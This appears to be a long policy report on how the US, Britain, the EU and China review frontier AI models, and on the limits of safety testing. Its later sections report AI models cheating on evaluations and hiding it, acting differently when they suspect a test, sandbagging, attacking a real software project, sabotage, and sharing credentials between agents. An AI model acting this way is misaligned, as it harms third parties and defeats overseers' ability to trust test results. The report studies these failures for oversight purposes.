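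Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress fears the second kind of restriction. He argues that the administration, which has already issued an order against "woke AI", could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. The conditions known from June all concern security, so his warning is about what secrecy would allow.

The Fable dispute would not have settled the status of weights, because Anthropic had no plans to publish them. In its complaint, Legion instead raised the protection for informational materials. A developer of open-weight models would be a much better plaintiff to test the status of weights.

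### Is this licensing?

After 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence to supply Fable 5 to foreigners. The wider debate is whether every developer of a frontier model now needs the government's permission in practice.

Conner argues that they do. Although no single step created a licensing system, Conner says, officials now influence the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Ball, writing from the right, reached the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), calling the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and adding that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to satisfy it. Ball has a stake in the argument, having taken a job at OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

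In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes formal pre-approval of AI models but thinks the current arrangement may be even worse. Under a law passed by Congress, an agency would have to give public reasons for a refusal and the developer could appeal, whereas Anthropic was given no public reasons and had no way to appeal.

Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave the critics their best evidence. A congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary order. Kessler answered that companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. He thus presented export controls as a possible consequence of not volunteering.

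There is a serious case that developers cooperate willingly. OpenAI agreed to a request, and no one has produced an order or an explicit threat behind it. Large developers may also have their own reasons to cooperate. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), written before the Fable ban, argues that a voluntary scheme lets leading firms borrow the authority of the state, help write the rules and keep smaller competitors out.

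Both interventions were also short. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June without a licence, so the government was not approving every release in advance then. The action that followed looks more like a product recall than a licensing system, and it ended once the company had fixed the fault. Governments need some power of this kind for real emergencies, and Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, provided Congress sets out a fair and transparent process.

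The recall argument works reasonably well for Fable but not for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had not released GPT-5.6 widely, officials did not publicly identify a fault in it, and the company waited for clearance before launching it broadly, so "de facto licensing" is a fair description of that release. Whether the term describes a lasting system depends on what would happen to a developer that refused a request. The nearest example is Anthropic. If Sacks's account is accurate, the government issued a legal order within hours of the company refusing its request.

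Other companies might not get the same treatment. In June, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. This is evidence against the existence of a general licensing system, but it strengthens the suspicion that officials were singling out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Stamos offered two explanations, and the public evidence does not rule out either. The charitable one is that officials worried about cybersecurity overreacted to something they did not fully understand, and the less charitable one is that they wanted an excuse to punish a disfavoured company.

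### Models with no off switch

All these methods depend on the company still being able to withdraw its model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

The obvious time to stop the release of an American open-weight model is just before publication. Commerce could send the developer an "is informed" letter on the ground that anyone abroad would be able to download the weights. This would be a more conventional use of export law than the Fable ban, because the weights would actually leave the country. But it would also raise the First Amendment problem most directly, because the government would be stopping a publication. A letter that arrived even a day after the release would achieve very little, since export regulations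 exempt software already in wide circulation and a penalty could not recover the copies people had downloaded.

Chinese developers can release models without the US government's approval. In mid-June, around the time of the Fable ban, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on terms that let anyone use and modify them. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for roughly 61 per cent of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a large service that directs requests to different models. Customers who lose access to an American model therefore have alternatives they already know how to use.

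The dormant Biden-era rule would not close this gap. It covers some weights trained abroad in facilities built around American chips, but its licence requirement applies to closed models. The US government can also restrict access to the chips, which limits what a foreign developer can train. That may slow the developer's next model, but it cannot stop the release of one already trained.

The Export Control Reform Act requires officials deciding whether to control an emerging technology to consider its development abroad, the effect of controls on American research, and how well the controls would limit its spread. Cremean (2026) concludes that, by these criteria, export controls on AI have marginal benefits at best. The Fable ban illustrates how foreign competition can limit those benefits, because in Anthropic's tests the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already do everything that Amazon's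 jailbreak had made Fable do.

A ban might still delay the spread of abilities that only the best closed models have. Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, argues that any ban can at best delay the problem, since open models are not far behind. Defenders could use the delay to fix their software, but they would need access to a strong model to find the flaws. For two weeks in June, the government's restrictions left even the vetted Glasswing partners without Mythos 5.

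## How do Britain, the European Union and China review models?

In June 2026, a letter from the US government cut European banks off from two advanced American models, and no European authority had a say in the decision. Governments outside the United States also review models, but their powers are quite different. Britain's AISI tests many of the best models before release but cannot delay them. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, though it relies mainly on tests that developers run or commission. China requires official clearance before a company offers a chatbot to the public, and its published tests mostly cover what the chatbot says, especially about politics.

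### Britain's voluntary access

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to give deeper access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Safety Institute*. The campaign group PauseAI objected at the time that a dangerous model might escape from a laboratory before deployment. The institute's original remit ranged from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its remit.

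The AI Security Institute (AISI) is still a research body. Its listed subjects include cyber misuse, the strength of safeguards, whether models behave as intended, how to control them if they do not, and their influence on people's opinions. In mid-2026 it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the October budget added £120 million. That is nearly two years of funding at the mid-2026 rate. The institute used to belong to the science department, but its government page now lists it under the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister.

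No law requires a developer to give AISI access to its models, and a company can ignore AISI's criticism. Each company makes its own agreement with AISI. Microsoft signed one in May 2026, when it also signed with CAISI. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that the AISI agreement covers high-risk capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations.

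The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a good deal. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, was its first public analysis of the trends in two years of testing, and the government plans further editions. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the trends report is not meant to make policy recommendations. AISI also publishes results for named models, and it reported its own accident in July fairly openly. It can test open-weight models without permission once the weights are out, and has assessed several Chinese models this way, but by then its findings come too late to change the release.

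CAISI is AISI's closest partner. The two institutes signed an agreement in April 2024, and by the end of that year they had published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The partnership continued through a change of US president and new names for both institutes, and in July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3 together. Sharing tests saves effort and lets CAISI, which has far less money, use British work.

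### When Washington closed the door

AISI depends on American companies, so the American government can interrupt its access. It apparently did so in September 2026.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chairman that no organisation outside the United States had the model, but that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released three more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the British until American authorities had finished testing.

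The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also handles the lists of trusted partners under the June framework. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is right, AISI could not have tested GPT-6 Astra until the Americans had finished with it. British officials quoted in the Financial Times suspected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, but a White House request would explain the September refusals equally well.

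On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as reversing an American policy that had required White House approval first. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives talked. The announcement did not name every model, and ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out.

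Narayan was confident of continued access but would not call it permanent, since Britain was relying on "someone else's technology", and that seems fair. It had been unclear since August whether the American framework lets developers share unreleased models with another government. The October announcement partly settles this, since it shows that they can as long as the White House does not object.

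### A British law, or an international agreement first

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, wants to put AISI's work on a legal footing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report published on 18 November, argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee found ten gaps in the British arrangements, including no legal right to examine models, no power to restrict or halt their deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases.

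The committee also acknowledges the main difficulty: American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction make most of the advanced models. Parliament could still attach conditions to offering a model in Britain, much as the European Union does. A developer that disliked the conditions might then exclude Britain from its launch, which would leave British banks and hospitals without a defensive tool. A law would be even less able to control weights that people can download from abroad.

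The British government has moved towards legislation more in what it says than in what it plans. In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". The closest thing to a concrete measure was a set of amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* lists the amendments, which deal with loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that the plans contain no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as a hospital or a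 power company.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, and the government has set no date for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the cyber bill does not fully deal with AI. The government had earlier rejected a legal "kill switch" for emergencies. It also did not support a backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI, which Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described as unlikely to get far.

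Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", at a summit in November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the group. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The technology should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish proposals for technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's help to other countries and to the companies.

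The urgency stems partly from a letter AISI sent to Burnham, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also warned that AI that improves itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, though it was highly uncertain about where this would lead. Burnham agreed that the world could not wait for November 2027.

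The guardrail on independent checks would give international backing to the kind of testing AISI does, but none of the four guardrails includes a way to stop a release. The compact also needs US consent, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

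### The European Union's duties for developers

The European Union has the legal powers that the British committee wants. Its AI Act imposes duties on every developer of a general-purpose model, and stricter duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale danger. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can add other models because of their abilities or reach, and a developer can argue that its model does not carry the risk. These criteria are public, unlike the American threshold.

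A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so officials can know about a model while it is still in training. Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft and intrusion. A developer that publishes its weights under a free licence is exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but these duties still apply if the model carries systemic risk. The reported American framework does not cover such models.

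The Commission also considers a broader range of dangers than the American order, which singles out cyber skills. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list adds disasters involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people and violations of fundamental rights.

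The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into steps. Developers that sign it start by writing a safety framework that defines the levels of risk at which they will act. Before each launch, they identify what could go wrong, test the model and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They explain the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the launch, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish it up to 15 working days later. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone suitable.

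So European officials normally read about the tests instead of running them. This makes sense for a regulator with few specialists, but it leaves the first judgement with the company. The public sees even less, because the reports are confidential and the Code requires developers to publish summaries only where that helps address systemic risk.

The Code is voluntary. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, notes that most of the leading Western developers have signed and that Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that stays out must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. (A separate code on labelling AI-generated content, with more than 180 signatories, has nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.)

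### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business paper Yicai, describes the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), obtain access to a model and evaluate it (Article 92), and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 101), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

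*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the power to evaluate as extending to models before their release. That may be so, but the Act does not require a developer to hand over a model in advance or wait for an answer. The Commission must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and it can do so only if the documents were insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. An order to withdraw a model would therefore probably take far longer than the 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly had in June. The company would at least know the order's legal basis and could challenge it in the EU's courts.

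A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, until 2 December 2027, and its rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products until 2 August 2028. It did not postpone enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models. The only grace period for these models is in the original Act, which gives those on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

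The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August (on the 29th according to Mondaq, or the 24th according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler). One set of requests for information covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after launch, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* warns that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can then evaluate a model itself.

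Mondaq also notes that the Office supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. It can therefore examine both the model and the filters around it.

The Office may have too few staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Dagens PS reports about 145 in the whole Office and cites researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate that supervising the most powerful models alone would take more than 150. The EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to compete with private companies for specialists. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps make up for the shortage, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under the Act, the panel can alert the Office to a dangerous model.

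Politics may restrain the Office as much as staffing does. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, fears that the Trump administration would treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned the Commission not to devote all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines.

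The Hugging Face intrusion in July exposed a more basic weakness, because OpenAI may not have had to report it to the EU. The Act's duties apply mainly to models on the market, and at least one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post.

### China's filing system

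Chinese law requires a review of AI services before the public can use them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any popular chatbot. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online content.

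The company first assesses its own service or hires someone to do so. It then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with information about its training data, its lists of blocked words and its test questions. Officials run their own tests, and the case goes up to the CAC's national office. Although the process is called "filing", in practice the company waits for acceptance before it launches. The CAC had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. An app that only uses a model the CAC has already accepted goes through a lighter local registration.

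A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets out what the assessment measures. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and must put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. When tested on samples from each, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions from the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of those from the second. The second bank includes questions about Chinese history and the political system,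 so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

The official part of the testing is less transparent. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials asked each model batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects or President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company in Hangzhou said that the company failed at first, for reasons that were never very clear, and that the whole process took months.

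China's filing process barely covers cyber and biological capabilities. An earlier version of the standard, from February 2024, directed companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards body issued in September 2025, discusses the same dangers at greater length, but it is only guidance. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for cyber and biological risks, but as research outside the filing process. A model can give acceptable answers and still be able to take over a company's network, as Kimi K3 did in one of AISI's simulations.

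The rules also leave a gap for open-weight models. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese company that runs its own chatbot for that public has to file it, but the Measures do not clearly require the company to file before posting the model's weights for download abroad, where an attacker could modify them.

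The CAC publishes lists of the services it has accepted, but not its assessments or its reasons for refusing a service. It can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules and can have foreign services blocked. Its formal powers are the strongest of the reviewers compared here, but its tests show the least about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Cooperation between countries

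Since 2024, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia have set up or announced their own institutes, most of them much smaller than AISI. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, launched an international network of these bodies in November 2024. They later replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The members compare methods and have run joint exercises, including one that tested how AI agents behave in different languages. This is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. The network has no authority over developers, and China was not among its founders.

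The United States and China have agreed on much less. Their officials held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step gave either country access to the other's unreleased models. CAISI evaluates Chinese models through the developers' public services or from published weights, which requires no agreement with Beijing. A shared testing method would be easier to negotiate than shared access, because neither government would have to show the other an unreleased model. Both countries belong to the G20, so the Manchester Compact could in principle provide such a method.

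The table compares the four systems as they stood in early December 2026.

| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state see the model before release? | Often, under voluntary agreements | Often, under voluntary agreements that Washington can interrupt | It receives a notice and usually a report; it rarely needs the model itself | Yes, for public services within China |
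| Who tests? | CAISI and security agencies | AISI | Developers and outside evaluators; the AI Office can test too | The company or its assessor, then the CAC |
| For what? | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber and biological misuse, safeguards, loss of control | Those risks, plus manipulation and threats to rights | Mainly forbidden content, discrimination and infringement of rights |
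| Are results published? | Some, recently for Chinese models | Many, at AISI's discretion | Mostly not; developers publish some summaries | Only the list of accepted services |
| Can the state block a release? | No licensing law, but it has used export controls and requests | No | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model, but launch needs no prior approval | Yes, for public services within China |

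## How far can the results be trusted?

Governments usually have to act on short tests, whatever power they have over a release. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month. Four days were enough to prove that the model could take over a simulated network, because a model that succeeds without cheating has the ability being tested. But more testing could not have proved that it was incapable of anything worse, because when a model fails, the testers may simply have run out of time, money or ideas.

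### Why a score is usually a floor

How well a model performs in a test depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out its best. Testers choose the model's tools, instructions and computing budget, and an attacker who chooses better ones or uses more computing power may get more out of the model than they did.

AISI's estimates of cyber skill depend on how many tokens it lets a model use. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured in human working time. To compare models on equal terms, it limited each to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its cyber ranges. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports AISI's view that this limit understates what models can do, particularly recent ones, which gain most from a larger budget. The best models also completed so many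 of the tasks that AISI could not put a firm upper limit on their skill.

Forecasts based on such measurements have been too low. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could handle was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. It later revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend as well.

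In December AISI called its Zero Energy results a "conservative estimate" of what the two Astra models can do, The Jakarta Post reported. But a score shows the minimum a model can do only under the conditions of the test, and in this test a router error that AISI's review had missed gave the models an advantage.

Cheating can also push a score above a model's real ability, since a model that finds the answer online has not shown that it can break into anything. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI put five leading models through 475 runs each, and all five cheated in some of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They searched for solutions, attacked the computers they were running on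 and probed the marking software for the answer. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

A model can undermine an evaluation's result by cheating. AISI gives the example of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheating significantly affected. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. They know of no successful cheating in those results, but they can't rule out cheating that they failed to notice. AISI also worries that faster release schedules will leave too little time to read the transcripts.

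### What a clean record proves

In a safeguard test, the good result is a long run of attempts in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model break a rule, and it never does. If the model's true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. The largest p that still gives such a record a 5 per cent chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

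If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

If customers made similar requests a million times a day, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. They might manage that with short questions and automatic marking, but not with attacks that take 15 hours each.

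The same arithmetic applies to cyber ranges, where there are far fewer runs. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 runs out of 12, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. The difference between 78 and 100 per cent hardly matters to a company under attack. Repeated failures need more careful interpretation, because a model that fails a range ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of 26 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once in ten further attempts.

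Small samples make comparisons unreliable too. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the original. Two equally capable versions could easily differ by that much through luck. The newer version also finished the industrial range, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of progress.

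All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred small variations on one jailbreak are closer to a single trial than to 300, and a real attacker changes approach after each failure. The 1 per cent figure is therefore the strongest conclusion testers can draw from such a record, and often they should draw a weaker one.

### When the model suspects a test

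Testers have a further problem if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which AISI staff helped to write, measures how well models recognise tests when asked. It uses 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models answered a series of questions about whether each transcript came from a test. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed families the newest model scored highest.

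This measurement is also sensitive to the choice of transcripts. All the models rated real conversations written by Claude as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini, so a tester who changes the mix can change the models' ranking. Li and colleagues also stress that recognising a test when asked is different from considering the possibility unprompted.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, AISI ran an alignment test on a pre-release version to see how the model behaved rather than what it could do. In 96 per cent of runs, the model considered, without being prompted, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

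AISI therefore saw almost nothing of how the model behaves when it does not consider that it might be in a test, so its good conduct in these tests is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. But the count includes runs in which the model raised the possibility and then dismissed it. The figure does not show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour or that the model was hiding anything, and it comes from one kind of test. It also casts little doubt on demonstrated skills, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test.

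Anthropic measures something closer to a change in behaviour. Its investigators look in the model's internal activity for signs that it is aware of being evaluated, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness is connected to a concrete choice. Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts from one set of audits, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous. The complaint is fair, since an official would need to know this to decide which way to adjust the results.

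Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of those in which it did not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

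OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases, but also in 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones.

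Hsu and Arnesen traced the gap to what the models inferred the test was for. Models that correctly inferred that they should respect warnings did so 61 per cent of the time. Models that inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions respected warnings only 23 per cent of the time, perhaps because they treated genuine warnings as an attacker's trick. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, but the experiment on stated purposes does not depend on that matching.

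Reviewers therefore cannot correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested by marking down every good result by a fixed amount. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) surveys other experiments in which the effects also differed in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

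Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if a developer excuses it by saying the model believed nothing was real. In their reruns of the July incident at AISI, Mythos 5 often justified an attack by calling its targets simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed.

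A model that recognises a capability test could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses whether a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring. The score would still be a lower bound on the model's capability, but it would be low enough to mislead anyone who relied on it.

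### The tested model and the released one

Testing a model without its safeguards measures what someone could do after defeating the filters or stealing the weights, while testing it with them measures what an ordinary customer can get and how hard it is to get more. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. One test without safeguards can therefore serve for both, but reviewers learn little about one from testing the safeguards on the other.

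Officials can misjudge the risk in either direction if they confuse tests of a model's capability with tests of its safeguards. AISI turned OpenAI's safeguards off for Zero Energy, so the result does not mean that any subscriber can take over a company for $50. Mathur reports that AISI lists safeguards and monitoring among the barriers that remain between the tested ability and a real attack. A reassuring result with safeguards on can go out of date overnight if someone publishes a new jailbreak, although the capability result would stay the same.

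The tested version may also differ from the released one. METR examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so the test overstated the released model's danger on that skill. Updates can instead make a test understate the danger, as happened with a newer version of Mythos Preview within about a month of the first announcement. New tools can also change what a model can access, even if the model itself stays the same.

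The number of agents also affects the risk. If one agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something serious on a task, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent agents does so is 63 per cent. Agents that communicate are not independent, so the chance could be higher or lower. During AISI's July tests, a Mythos 5 agent published its own login details so that other agents could use the account, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A test of a single agent in a sealed environment could not have detected this.

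### Flaws caught and flaws missed

Official testers have found real faults that developers then addressed. In 2025, for example, Anthropic addressed faults that the American and British institutes had reported. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers were already working on their defences, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to AISI.

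A model's behaviour is harder to fix than a filter. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to produce outputs that contradicted its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not seem to have either problem. AISI cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might have detected that they were being tested.

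Pre-release testing missed the most serious fault in the public record. Seven weeks after Mythos 5's launch, official testers at AISI found by accident that the model had attacked a real software project. Anthropic then replayed the incident from a point partway through. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. A difference that large should have been easy to find before the launch if anyone had thought to set up that situation. AISI has since searched about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour.

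Fable 5 is a less clear case. Before its launch, testers reported that they had found no universal jailbreak. That finding was right, and Amazon's later technique was not a universal jailbreak either, but the finding did not prepare officials for a narrower weakness that led to a ban.

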